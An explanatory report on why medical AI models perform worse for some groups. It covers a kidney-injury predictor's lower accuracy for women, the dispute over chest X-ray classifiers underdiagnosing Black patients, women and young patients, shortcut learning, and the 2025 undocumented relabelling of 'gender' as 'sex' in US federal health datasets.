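Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and by then the damage is often hard to reverse. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, published a model that predicted the condition up to 48 hours in advance. DeepMind developed it from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The model predicted 55.8% of episodes in hospital, with two false alerts for every correct one.

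Women were 6.38% of the patients in the training data. The model caught 44.8% of episodes in women and 56.0% in men. The 2021 review by Chen and colleagues attributed this gap to the small share of women. But 6.38% of 703,782 patients is about 45,000 women, more than the whole intensive care sample in the experiment on clinical notes, so it wasn't obvious that the model had too few women to learn from.

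DeepMind did not release the model, so outsiders could not test it on other patients. Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan built an approximation of it and published the results in 2022. The study is also a chapter of Cao's dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024).

The kidney model used records of 278,813 patients, 94% of them men, from 118 VA hospitals. Every six hours, it predicted whether a patient would develop kidney injury in the next 48 hours, and how severe it would be. In stage 1, creatinine rises modestly. In stage 2 it doubles, and in stage 3 it more than triples or reaches a very high level. Patients who need dialysis have a further category.

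The VA's computers could not efficiently train the kind of neural network DeepMind preferred. The Michigan team instead used gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. DeepMind had also tried this type of model. The Michigan version used 1,467 inputs, compared with DeepMind's 3,599, and left out billing codes. Its AUC for any kidney injury was 0.820, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's version, so its results may not match the original's in every detail.

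At the VA, the rebuilt model was slightly less accurate for women than for men when predicting any kidney injury (an AUC of 0.794, against 0.819). The difference was much larger for injuries of stage 3 or worse (0.711, against 0.839). The model also overestimated women's risk of any kidney injury, which would tend to cause false alarms more than missed cases. It showed no such difference between racial groups. Cao suggests this may be because Black patients were a fairly large share of the VA's data, about 20%.

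### Adding women from another hospital

If the only problem was too few women in the training data, adding more should help. The team continued training the model on 33,077 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, half of them by women, which added ten trees to the original 160. They tested both versions on other patients from Michigan and from the VA. The table gives the AUC for predicting kidney injury of stage 3 or worse.

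| Where and with which model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, original model | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan, updated model | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| VA, original model | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| VA, updated model | 0.691 | 0.828 |

The update raised the AUC for women at Michigan by 0.09 and roughly halved their gap with men, from 0.06 to 0.03. For women at the VA, the gap grew slightly, from about 0.13 to 0.14. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao said that this result "surprised us to some extent".

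Even the improvement at Michigan is not clear evidence that adding women helped. The new records came from both men and women there, and the update raised the overall AUC for stage 2 or worse from 0.655 to 0.818, with similar gains for each sex. The update evidently adapted the model to a different hospital. To isolate the effect of adding women, the team would have had to compare this update with one that used only Michigan's men. The update also made predictions of dialysis slightly worse for both sexes.

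Differences in age, race and health between the two groups of women do not seem to explain the poor results at the VA. Michigan's women were younger on average, more often white, and far more likely to have heart failure (23.2% against 6.5%). To check whether this mattered, the team drew a sample of Michigan women who resembled the VA's women in average age and in the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model's AUC in this sample was 0.856, almost the same as for Michigan women in general.

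Cao concludes that differences in how the VA treats women are a more likely explanation. For example, if VA doctors measured women's creatinine less often than men's, the model would have less information about women, and some of their kidney injuries would never enter the records. In the error formula, this would add noise to women's predictions that records from Michigan couldn't remove. But the team didn't test this, and patients matched on four characteristics could still differ in other ways.

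Chance is also a serious possible explanation for the worse results in VA women after the update. Only 94 women in the VA sample developed stage 3 injury or worse, and the test set, which held a fifth of the patients, probably included about 20 of them. The model made several predictions for each woman, which makes the sample look larger than it is. The published margin of error for the original model's AUC in VA women was already wide, from 0.652 to 0.770. Men's results were well above that range, so there is fairly good evidence that the model did worse for women than for men at the VA, but very weak evidence that the update made women's results worse.

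The 2021 review by Chen and colleagues cites related work that reversed the order of training. Training first on balanced data and then fine-tuning on unbalanced data did not reliably remove the imbalance. Together with the Michigan study, this suggests that balanced data from elsewhere are a poor substitute for good data on the women the model will serve.

By the time of Cao's dissertation, the VA had not deployed DeepMind's model, so its lower accuracy for women had not affected anyone's care there. DeepMind had published both the share of women in its data and the lower detection rate for them, which helped critics raise the problem before any hospital relied on the model. Those figures could not show why the model was less accurate for women.

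Later work has tested kidney models more widely. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, describes one with an AUC of 0.884 for stage 2 or 3 injury among 16,760 intensive care patients in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy. This is good evidence that such models can work outside the VA, but a single AUC for all patients can't show whether a model works equally well for women.

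### Too few records or wrong labels?

In the kidney study, the hospital and the mix of patients changed at the same time. Experiments can change one thing at a time by deliberately damaging a dataset. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues did this with seven datasets. Five were tables of data on topics such as income and crime. The other two were a collection of chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 skin images from two online atlases.

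The researchers first removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data. In a separate experiment, they kept the records but changed a share of the group's positive labels to negative, as if doctors had missed those cases. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times. They measured the difference between the two groups in the share of true cases that the model detected. For the skin images, the model had to distinguish tumours, whether benign or malignant, from other skin conditions.

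| Change to the training data | Skin images: light minus dark skin | Chest X-rays: men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | 1 point |
| Remove 80% of the group's records | 11 points | 3 points |
| Remove all of the group's records | 11 points | 6 points |
| Mislabel 20% of the group's true cases | 16 points | 9 points |
| Mislabel 80% of the group's true cases | 21 points | 40 points |
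| Mislabel all of the group's true cases | 28 points | 48 points |

Mislabelling a fifth of the cases did more damage than removing the whole group. For skin images, the small increase after removing every picture of dark skin could have been due to chance. The other datasets gave broadly similar results. The clear exception was a dataset on income, where the gap rose from 8 points to 21 when the team removed all women.

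The third factor was proxies (distinct from proxy labels), meaning information from which a model can work out a person's group. The researchers measured these by training a second model to guess the group from the other data. Its AUC was 0.998 for sex in the chest X-rays and 0.895 for skin type in the skin images, but only about 0.69 for race in two of the tabular datasets. In those two, even mislabelling every positive case in the group produced no statistically clear increase in the gap. With weak proxies, a model can't easily apply a false pattern to one group only. Medical images seem to contain very strong proxies, which makes wrong labels especially dangerous there.

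The team also suggests that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The results for skin images support this only weakly. With 20% of cases mislabelled, leaving out images of dark skin reduced the gap by 5 points, but the result varied by 8 points between repetitions. For chest X-rays, leaving out women made the gap slightly larger.

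The experiments on missing records have a more basic limit. Dark skin made up only 14% of the skin images before the team removed any, so the experiment compared a small number of dark-skin images with an even smaller number, or none. It didn't test what would happen if developers added enough images to make the groups equal, which is what people who call for diverse data usually want. The 9-point gap in the untouched data could come from too few images of dark skin, wrong diagnoses in the atlases, a different mix of diseases, or all of these. The task was also coarse. A model may be able to learn what a tumour looks like from light skin alone but still need images of dark skin to recognise a particular cancer.

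This may explain why the results seem to conflict with those of Daneshjou and colleagues, who closed a gap by retraining on varied images. They added biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and their task was to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Adding patients is likely to help only when their labels are reliable and their disease looks different enough for the model to learn something new.

### Using scarce records for testing

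The researchers warn against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. They advise developers who have few good records from a disadvantaged group to use those records first to test models, and only then to consider them for training. They also recommend trying several labels, in case one is biased.

The advice to test first seems right, because testing a model on only a few patients from a group gives a rough estimate of its accuracy for that group. Suppose a hospital's test data include 20 women who developed severe kidney injury, and the model detected 15 of the cases. Its true detection rate for women could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. With 300 such women and the same detection rate, the range would be about 70% to 80%. Adding the extra 280 women to a training set of 180,000 patients would hardly change the model, but adding them to the test set would help show whether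 it was safe to use on women.

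## Chest X-ray classifiers and the dispute over the cause of their errors

Testing a model on enough patients from each group shows how often it fails them, but not why. Since 2021, researchers have argued about why chest X-ray models miss more disease in some groups than in others. The errors could come from wrong labels, differences between the patient groups, or the rule that turns a model's score into a decision.

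### How the collections were made

Much of the research uses three public collections from American hospitals.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

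Labeling 700,000 images by hand would have taken radiologists a very long time, so the datasets' creators ran software over the reports that radiologists had already written. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the software marked each condition on a list as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the study that started the dispute, counted everything except "positive" as negative. An image with no positive condition got the label "no finding", so it counted as healthy if the radiologist wrote only that pneumonia was possible.

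The labels contain many errors. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) cite a comparison with radiologists' annotations in which CheXpert's "no finding" label had an F1 score of 0.76. The F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases that received the label, and a perfect score is 1. If both shares were 0.76, about a quarter of the "no finding" labels would be wrong. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues wrote, nobody had checked whether the labelling software made more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others.

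The collections also differ in whom they include. The NIH Clinical Center admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance data only for patients who were at some point admitted to intensive care, so roughly 100,000 images of people who came only to the emergency department lack them. Comparisons by race in that collection therefore describe unusually sick patients.

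### Whom the models missed

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a standard neural network on each collection and on all three combined. They defined underdiagnosis as giving an ill patient the label "no finding". For a group g, the underdiagnosis rate is

P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is ill and belongs to g).

In MIMIC-CXR, the models missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. The rate of missed illness was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. It was higher in Hispanic women than in white women, and highest among people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest overlapping groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

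The pattern varied between collections. *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study, reports that in CheXpert the models missed illness only slightly more often in women than in men. In ChestX-ray14, they missed illness more often in men and in patients over 80, although the test set had very few patients of that age.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) measured these gaps in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained similar models and set the threshold so that each missed 20% of ill patients overall. In MIMIC-CXR, the model missed 25% of ill Black patients, 19% of ill White patients and 17% of ill Asian patients. It missed 21% of ill women and 19% of ill men. In CheXpert, the rates were 23% for Black patients and 20% for everyone else, with no difference between the sexes.

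Such errors could harm patients if a hospital used a model to decide which X-rays doctors read first, because those wrongly labelled healthy would wait longer. The researchers trained these models for their studies, so no patient's care depended on them.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups whose illnesses were missed more often generally had fewer false alarms. If the models were simply worse at reading these patients' images, they should have made more errors of both kinds. The team concluded that the models were selectively labelling these patients healthy, and that they might be amplifying an existing bias in doctors' diagnoses.

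### One threshold, two error rates

Bernhardt and colleagues replied that such gaps can appear without bias against a group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used a single threshold for all patients, although the groups differed in age and disease prevalence. In CheXpert, 7% of images from White women over 40 and 9% of images from Black women over 40 had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15% and 21%.

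Suppose, for example, that X-rays look either nearly clear or suspicious. In every group, 20% of people with nearly clear images are ill, as are 80% of people with suspicious ones. A model estimates these risks exactly and predicts "no finding" whenever the risk of illness is below 50%. It classifies 1,000 images from older patients and 1,000 from younger ones.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
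|---|---|---|
| Nearly clear images | 200 | 800 |
| Suspicious images | 800 | 200 |
| Ill patients | 680 | 320 |
| Ill patients whom the model misses | 40 (6%) | 160 (50%) |
| Healthy patients | 320 | 680 |
| Healthy patients whom the model flags | 160 (50%) | 40 (6%) |

The model gives identical images the same result and every label is correct, but it misses half of the ill younger patients and only 6% of the ill older ones. It also raises fewer false alarms for the younger patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective bias, so the pattern alone can't establish bias.

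A difference in disease rates would not produce the gap by itself, because the model would miss the same share of ill patients in both groups if their images looked the same. In the example, illness is also harder to see in the younger patients. It may also be harder to see in the Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. Counts from Glocker and colleagues imply that about 27% of Black patients' images with some recorded illness showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 38% of White patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the ill patients their models missed were less likely than other ill patients to have an effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. Part of the racial gap may therefore come from a different mix of diseases, as some researchers argue for skin images.

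### When the test has the same errors as the training data

Wrong labels are a more serious difficulty. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so any systematic errors in the labels appeared in both sets. A model that copied those errors would then score higher on the test than one that recognised the overlooked illness, as happens when untested patients are recorded as healthy.

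Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the test can reveal bias only if its labels are largely correct. But then the training labels must be largely correct too, which makes it hard to say where the model learned to underdiagnose. This argument counts against the claim that the models learned doctors' bias from the labels. It is weaker against other explanations, since a model trained on correct labels can still do badly for a group if it had too few examples from that group or relied on a misleading image feature.

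Developers can correct for a different mix of patients by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. But if radiologists overlooked disease in one group, someone has to relabel the images. In the experiment on mislabelled X-rays described earlier, hiding a fifth of women's true cases opened a gap of 9 points, which suggests how much such missed cases could matter.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu published a second criticism, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), alongside the first. According to Lee's news article *Diagnosis* (2022) in The Pathologist, the original team accepted several of the points, on the differences in disease rates, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models.

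The team had already answered part of the criticism in their 2021 paper. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when groups have different rates of disease, because a patient whose illness is missed is at a disadvantage whatever the statistical reason. They also explained why they had not set a separate threshold for each group. Thresholds for small groups would be unreliable, overlapping groups would require many more thresholds, and the hospital would need to know each patient's race. Reducing missed cases in one group would also increase its false alarms.

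In the invented example, catching the 160 missed younger patients would require flagging all 800 with nearly clear images, 640 of whom are healthy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. A second look by a radiologist takes little effort, but a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

### Rebalancing the test

Glocker and colleagues tested how much of the gap came from the mix of patients. They kept the trained models unchanged and drew new test sets from the existing test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The table shows the share of cases the models missed.

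| | Black patients, original test | White patients, original test | Black patients, rebalanced | White patients, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any illness, MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Any illness, CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 21% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 29% | 23% | 28% | 22% |

For illness in general, rebalancing removed nearly all of the racial gap, which is good evidence that most of the gap came from differences in age and disease between the groups. For pleural effusion, the gap stayed at 5 to 6 points. Black patients also had fewer false alarms for effusion, and the AUC was similar for both groups. The models therefore seem to separate patients with effusion from those without it about as well in both groups, but give Black patients lower scores.

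The team also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The model trained in Boston missed 23% of illness in Stanford's Black patients, the same as the model trained at Stanford. On Boston's images, both models missed 25%. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap comes more from the test images than from the models. But both collections come from American teaching hospitals, and the same kind of software labeled them, so both models could have learned the same bias.

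Rebalancing helps explain a gap in error rates, but a classifier used at a hospital with the original mix of patients would still miss a quarter of the illness in Black patients. The method also relies on the recorded labels, so it can't reveal illness that radiologists overlooked.

### Race in the image

A model can treat groups differently only if it can tell them apart. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The models achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on, although radiologists generally assume that nobody can identify a patient's race from an X-ray. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

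The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, disease labels alone reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build combined gave about 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. Models could still predict race from images that filters had degraded until no anatomy was recognisable. In most cases, one ninth of the image was nearly as informative as the whole, so developers can't remove the information about race by cropping or masking part of the picture.

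The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race much less accurately. The models seemed to predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues could also recover race from the internal features of models trained only to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues object that this doesn't show the models use race. The features are a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and the network's last layer weights these numbers to make a prediction. The list can contain information about race that the last layer doesn't use, so recovering race from it is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

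### Shortcuts and new hospitals

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, for example, so a model can learn to detect the drain. It will then do well on patients who have already had treatment and miss those who still need it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. This works if one hospital has many more cases, but the model fails at new hospitals.

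Race, sex and age can become shortcuts too. If a group has less recorded disease in the training data, a model that recognises the group can improve its average accuracy by lowering that group's scores. Nobody has shown that this causes the remaining gap in pleural effusion, but it could, because the condition is less common in Black patients' images in both collections.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran the largest set of tests of the idea that models use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, a collapsed lung or no finding. For each model, they measured how easily they could recover patients' age, sex and race from its internal features, and how much its rate of missed disease differed between groups. Models that encoded more demographic information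 tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding" and 0.71 for race in models predicting effusion. These results support the shortcut explanation but don't prove it, because the same training settings could affect both the encoding and the gaps.

The team then tried to remove the shortcuts. One method, GroupDRO, gives more weight during training to the group with the worst results. Another, DANN, trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the classifier's features, and penalises the classifier when the guess is right. In models trained to detect an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. These methods closed the gap with little loss in AUC.

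However, the fairer models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups when predicting "no finding". This follows from the arithmetic in the invented example, where the model is perfectly calibrated for both age groups. Equalising its missed cases would require treating the same risk differently in young and old patients.

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on images from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models that were fairer in Boston were often no fairer on these images, although the more accurate models generally remained more accurate. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic that the team compared, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was weakly positive. But for effusion and age, fairness transferred almost perfectly.

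A gap between groups can appear when a model is used on images from a different hospital. A model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" missed illness about equally often in men and women there. On the Boston images, its rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. This left the rate 3.2 points higher for women, a gap that testing only at Stanford would not have revealed.

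Developers usually can't see a future hospital's data, so the team looked for the best way to choose a model without it. Across 42 tests, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. On average, DANN was the best training method. These rules of thumb are useful but don't replace testing on the new hospital's own patients. Yang and colleagues caution against removing all demographic information, because sex and age affect the risk of some diseases.

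### Newer models and automated searches

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as radiologists' reports, so developers don't need a separate label for each disease. This avoids the labelling software but keeps the radiologists' judgements. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that such a model also underdiagnosed some groups more than others in MIMIC-CXR. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The study's 2024 preprint also reported higher rates in Black women. As in 2021, groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms. A large age gap would be expected if younger patients' illnesses are harder to see, so this finding doesn't settle the older dispute.

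Researchers found most known shortcuts by inspecting images manually. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), a study by Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, proposes G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or the year of the image, two scores. Utility measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the label, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image or other data. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

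The team applied it to 25,331 skin images that doctors had labelled as malignant or benign. The highest-risk attributes were the year and the original height and width of the image, which probably indicate the camera or clinic. A model could still infer them after the team resized every image to the same dimensions. The researchers estimate that relying on such a shortcut could, in the worst case, lower a model's AUC by about 0.2 at a hospital where the shortcut no longer worked. In intensive care records from MIMIC-III, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, which fits the evidence that test orders reflect what doctors were thinking.

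Drenkow and colleagues did not test G-AUDIT on chest X-rays, though they expect it to find shortcuts such as chest drains. It can detect that shortcut only if someone has recorded which patients had a drain. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a collection that combined images from a cancer clinic, where rulers often appeared beside the lesions, with images from a general clinic. If nobody had recorded the rulers, the tool might still flag the clinic, but a person would have to work out why the clinic mattered.

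The tool also relies on the labels being correct, so it can't detect illness that doctors missed. A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is safe for every group. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the skin images, but a collection in which nearly everyone had light skin would also score close to zero, even if a model trained on it did badly on dark skin.

Zhang, Dunn, Naseem and Kim change the training instead. Their method, CMAC-MMD, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, pushes a model to be similarly certain of its diagnoses across overlapping groups, and doesn't need patients' race or sex once the model is in use. According to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), the gap in detected cases fell from 50 points to 26 for skin cancer and from 41 to 31 for glaucoma, while the AUC rose slightly in both. These are large improvements, but the remaining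 gaps are larger than any racial gap that Glocker and colleagues found in chest X-rays. The method also relies on recorded diagnoses, which may be biased.

### What would settle the cause

Under-representation explains little of the racial gap in chest X-ray classifiers' errors. Only 4% of the MIMIC-CXR images that Glocker and colleagues used came from Asian patients, compared with 19% from Black patients, yet the model missed illness least often in Asian patients. Its AUC was also similar across racial groups.

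The mix of patients explains much more, since rebalancing cut the gap for general illness from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR and from 3 to zero in CheXpert. That mix depends on who comes to the hospital and who gets an X-ray, so it results from data collection, but not necessarily from inequality. Black patients in CheXpert were 5 to 8 years younger on average than the other groups, which could reflect the population around Stanford, earlier illness or unequal access to care. Researchers can't tell which from the images. Using a single threshold then turned the differences between patients into different rates of missed illness, and the people who build and use the model are responsible for that choice.

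Nobody knows how much wrong labels contribute. The collections' documentation discloses that software extracted the labels, but not whether the errors are more common in one group. To find out, researchers would need a test set that used evidence other than the original report, such as a CT scan or a later diagnosis, to establish who was ill. It would have to include a random sample of people whom radiologists had labelled healthy, because any overlooked illness would be among them. Radiologists who didn't know the patients' race could also grade how visible each illness was, so that researchers could compare equally difficult cases.

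Such a test set would need about 1,100 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 25% and 20%. The private test set used for CheXpert's public ranking of models had only 200 images. With a large enough set, researchers could train one model on the original labels and another on corrected labels for the same images, and see whether the 5 to 6 point gap in pleural effusion closed.

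## Health datasets altered after collection

Researchers can relabel old chest X-rays because the images still exist. Other records change after collection, sometimes without documentation. An agency can rename a column in a published dataset, and a developer can merge small groups or delete incomplete records before training a model. These changes can make a group that was well represented in the original data hard to find.

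### How "gender" became "sex" in federal datasets

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to recognise two sexes, male and female. Agencies began removing the word "gender" from their documents. Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, examined whether agencies had also changed existing health datasets. They published the results in *The Lancet* that July.

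Federal agencies keep metadata on their datasets, such as each one's title, description and contents. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* describes how Freilich and Kesselheim used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to compare current metadata with older copies in the Internet Archive. The datasets came from the VA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its parent department, Health and Human Services. The comparison covered 20 January to 25 March 2025.

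About half of the 232 datasets had changed substantially. In 106 of them, "gender" had become "sex", according to Galvin's *Trump officials ‘secretly’ changed US health data in ‘gender ideology’ crackdown* (2025). The changes affected how the data were classified, for example in column headers, in 89 datasets and descriptive text in about 25. Only 15 of the altered datasets, roughly one in eight, had a note about the change. Among the few changes unrelated to gender, "social determinants of health" became "non medical factors" in four datasets.

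One of the altered files covers veterans' use of health care in 2021. The VA published it in 2022 and did not change it until March 2025, when the "gender" column was renamed "sex". Unless a note records the change, a developer who downloads such a file has no indication that the column was renamed. A form like the Healthsheet, which includes questions about versions, helps only if someone keeps it up to date.

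The figure of one half applies only to the 232 datasets, not to all federal health data. Galvin describes these as datasets that agencies had edited during those two months, excluding those with regular updates. Many others had no archived copy to compare. Freilich and Kesselheim compared words, not numbers, so they could not tell whether any values had changed. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent, because the old one had used both terms for the same data. Some of the edits may therefore have been corrections, though agencies should still have logged them.

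### Restored pages and removed questions

Agencies also took whole datasets offline. An earlier paper that Freilich co-wrote counted 203 databases that the CDC removed between 21 January and 11 February 2025. Doctors for America, an organisation of physicians, sued. In July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) cancelled the two directives requiring health agencies to remove material. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data* reported that the court also ordered the agencies to restore the pages and datasets that the plaintiffs relied on, and to reverse any substantial changes to them.

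The government finished reviewing all 222 pages on the plaintiffs' list in December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Final Compliance Report* (2025). Doctors for America's *Federal Government Restores Access to Critical Public Health Data* (2025) reports that 195 were restored. The other 27 presumably fell outside the order. Stobbe's *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites* (2025) reports that officials in a separate case agreed to restore more than 100 websites and resources. The health department said at the time that it remained committed to removing "radical gender and DEI ideology" from federal programmes.

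The July order applied only to pages that the plaintiffs had listed, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* does not include the VA among the defendants. The order therefore did not require the VA to change the veterans' file back.

Restored data can also go out of date. Axios' *Trump admin agrees to restore public health webpages* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the CDC would have the resources to update the restored pages. In October 2025, researchers checked 82 CDC databases that had previously been updated at least monthly and found that updates to 38 had paused, according to HealthDay's *Long pauses in CDC surveillance databases may compromise public health decision making* (2026).

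In a larger change, agencies have stopped asking some questions. *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (Bouton and Redfield, 2026) counts about 360 federal surveys, forms and other collections that dropped at least one question on these topics in the year after the executive order. Of these, 338 dropped gender identity. At least 60 dropped questions or answers on sexual orientation, which the order had not explicitly required. Agencies made 300 of the changes through a procedure for "non-substantive" edits, and only 34 through the formal process that invites public comment.

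Removals have continued in other subjects. By 5 October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries, including 38 terminated datasets on topics from health to petroleum storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned in September that dropping questions on race and ethnicity could speed up a second wave of cuts to demographic data. States can fill part of this gap. *A New Playbook* notes that the federal race and ethnicity categories are a minimum and that states may collect more detail.

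### Effects on research and possible effects on models

Removing survey questions has already limited research. Medicare added a gender identity question to its member survey in 2023, but too few transgender people took part that year for a reliable estimate, according to KFF's *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection Related to Sexual Orientation*. Researchers often solve this problem by combining several years of answers, but they can't here because the question has since been removed. The national crime survey has also dropped its gender identity question, so researchers can no longer identify transgender people in its new data, as the Williams Institute's *Erasure of Anti-Trans Violence Data in the United States* (2026) explains.

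The effects on medical models are so far a prediction. Freilich and Kesselheim did not test any models, and most of the models in the earlier cases were trained on hospital records and images, not federal surveys.

Renaming a column in a dataset could mislead a developer. Suppose a survey asked people their gender, and a transgender woman answered "female". The agency later renames the column "sex" without changing her answer. If a developer then combines the survey with hospital records in which "sex" means sex at birth, "female" will have two meanings in the training data, but the model will treat them as one. The meaning of an answer can also change between years of a single survey. Medicare's survey used to ask for the sex on a person's original birth certificate and now asks for "sex" without explanation, so some people may answer differently than before.

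Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the error. KFF estimates that over 2 million adults in the United States are transgender, which is less than 1% of all adults. If the confusion raised a model's error rate for them from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. To find the problem, someone would have to test the model separately on transgender patients, which requires a data field that identifies them.

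Hospital records are a poor substitute for the lost survey questions. *When algorithms infer gender* describes how clinicians often don't ask about gender identity, so researchers try to identify transgender patients from diagnosis codes, some of which use outdated terms such as "trans-sexualism". Losing the ability to check how well models work for transgender patients seems a more likely harm than a model learning something false from a renamed column.

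### Merging, deleting and filling in

Developers and dataset curators can produce similar results through routine data cleaning. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of international recommendations, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) warn that merging small groups into "other" or "mixed" categories can hide them. They also note that curators sometimes remove patients who don't fit a binary gender field.

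Merging groups can hide large errors. In the earlier heart failure example, a predicted risk of 20% looked perfectly calibrated overall but was half the true risk for group B. If a curator had merged the two groups into "other", nobody could have found the error. The National Youth Tobacco Survey similarly replaced seven possible answers about sexual orientation with "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual".

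Many statistical methods need a value in every field, so developers often delete incomplete records. This reduces a group's share of the data if its records have more gaps, which Alderman and colleagues report is more likely for underserved populations. If a minority makes up a share p of the original records, its share after deletion is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × d),

where c is the proportion of the minority's records that are complete and d is the same proportion for the majority.

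Suppose a dataset has 9,000 patients from a majority and 1,000 from a minority. Each field is filled in for 95% of the majority and 85% of the minority, and gaps in different fields are unrelated. The table shows what remains when the developer keeps only patients with no gaps in the fields the model uses.

| Fields the model uses | Majority patients left | Minority patients left | Minority's share |
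|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 8,550 | 850 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 6,964 | 444 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 5,389 | 197 | 3.5% |

If a model uses ten fields, and each is missing 10 percentage points more often for minority patients, dropping incomplete records can remove four fifths of those patients. Missing values tend to cluster in the same patients' records, so the loss would usually be smaller. The patients who remain may also be unusual, since people with complete test results tend to be sicker.

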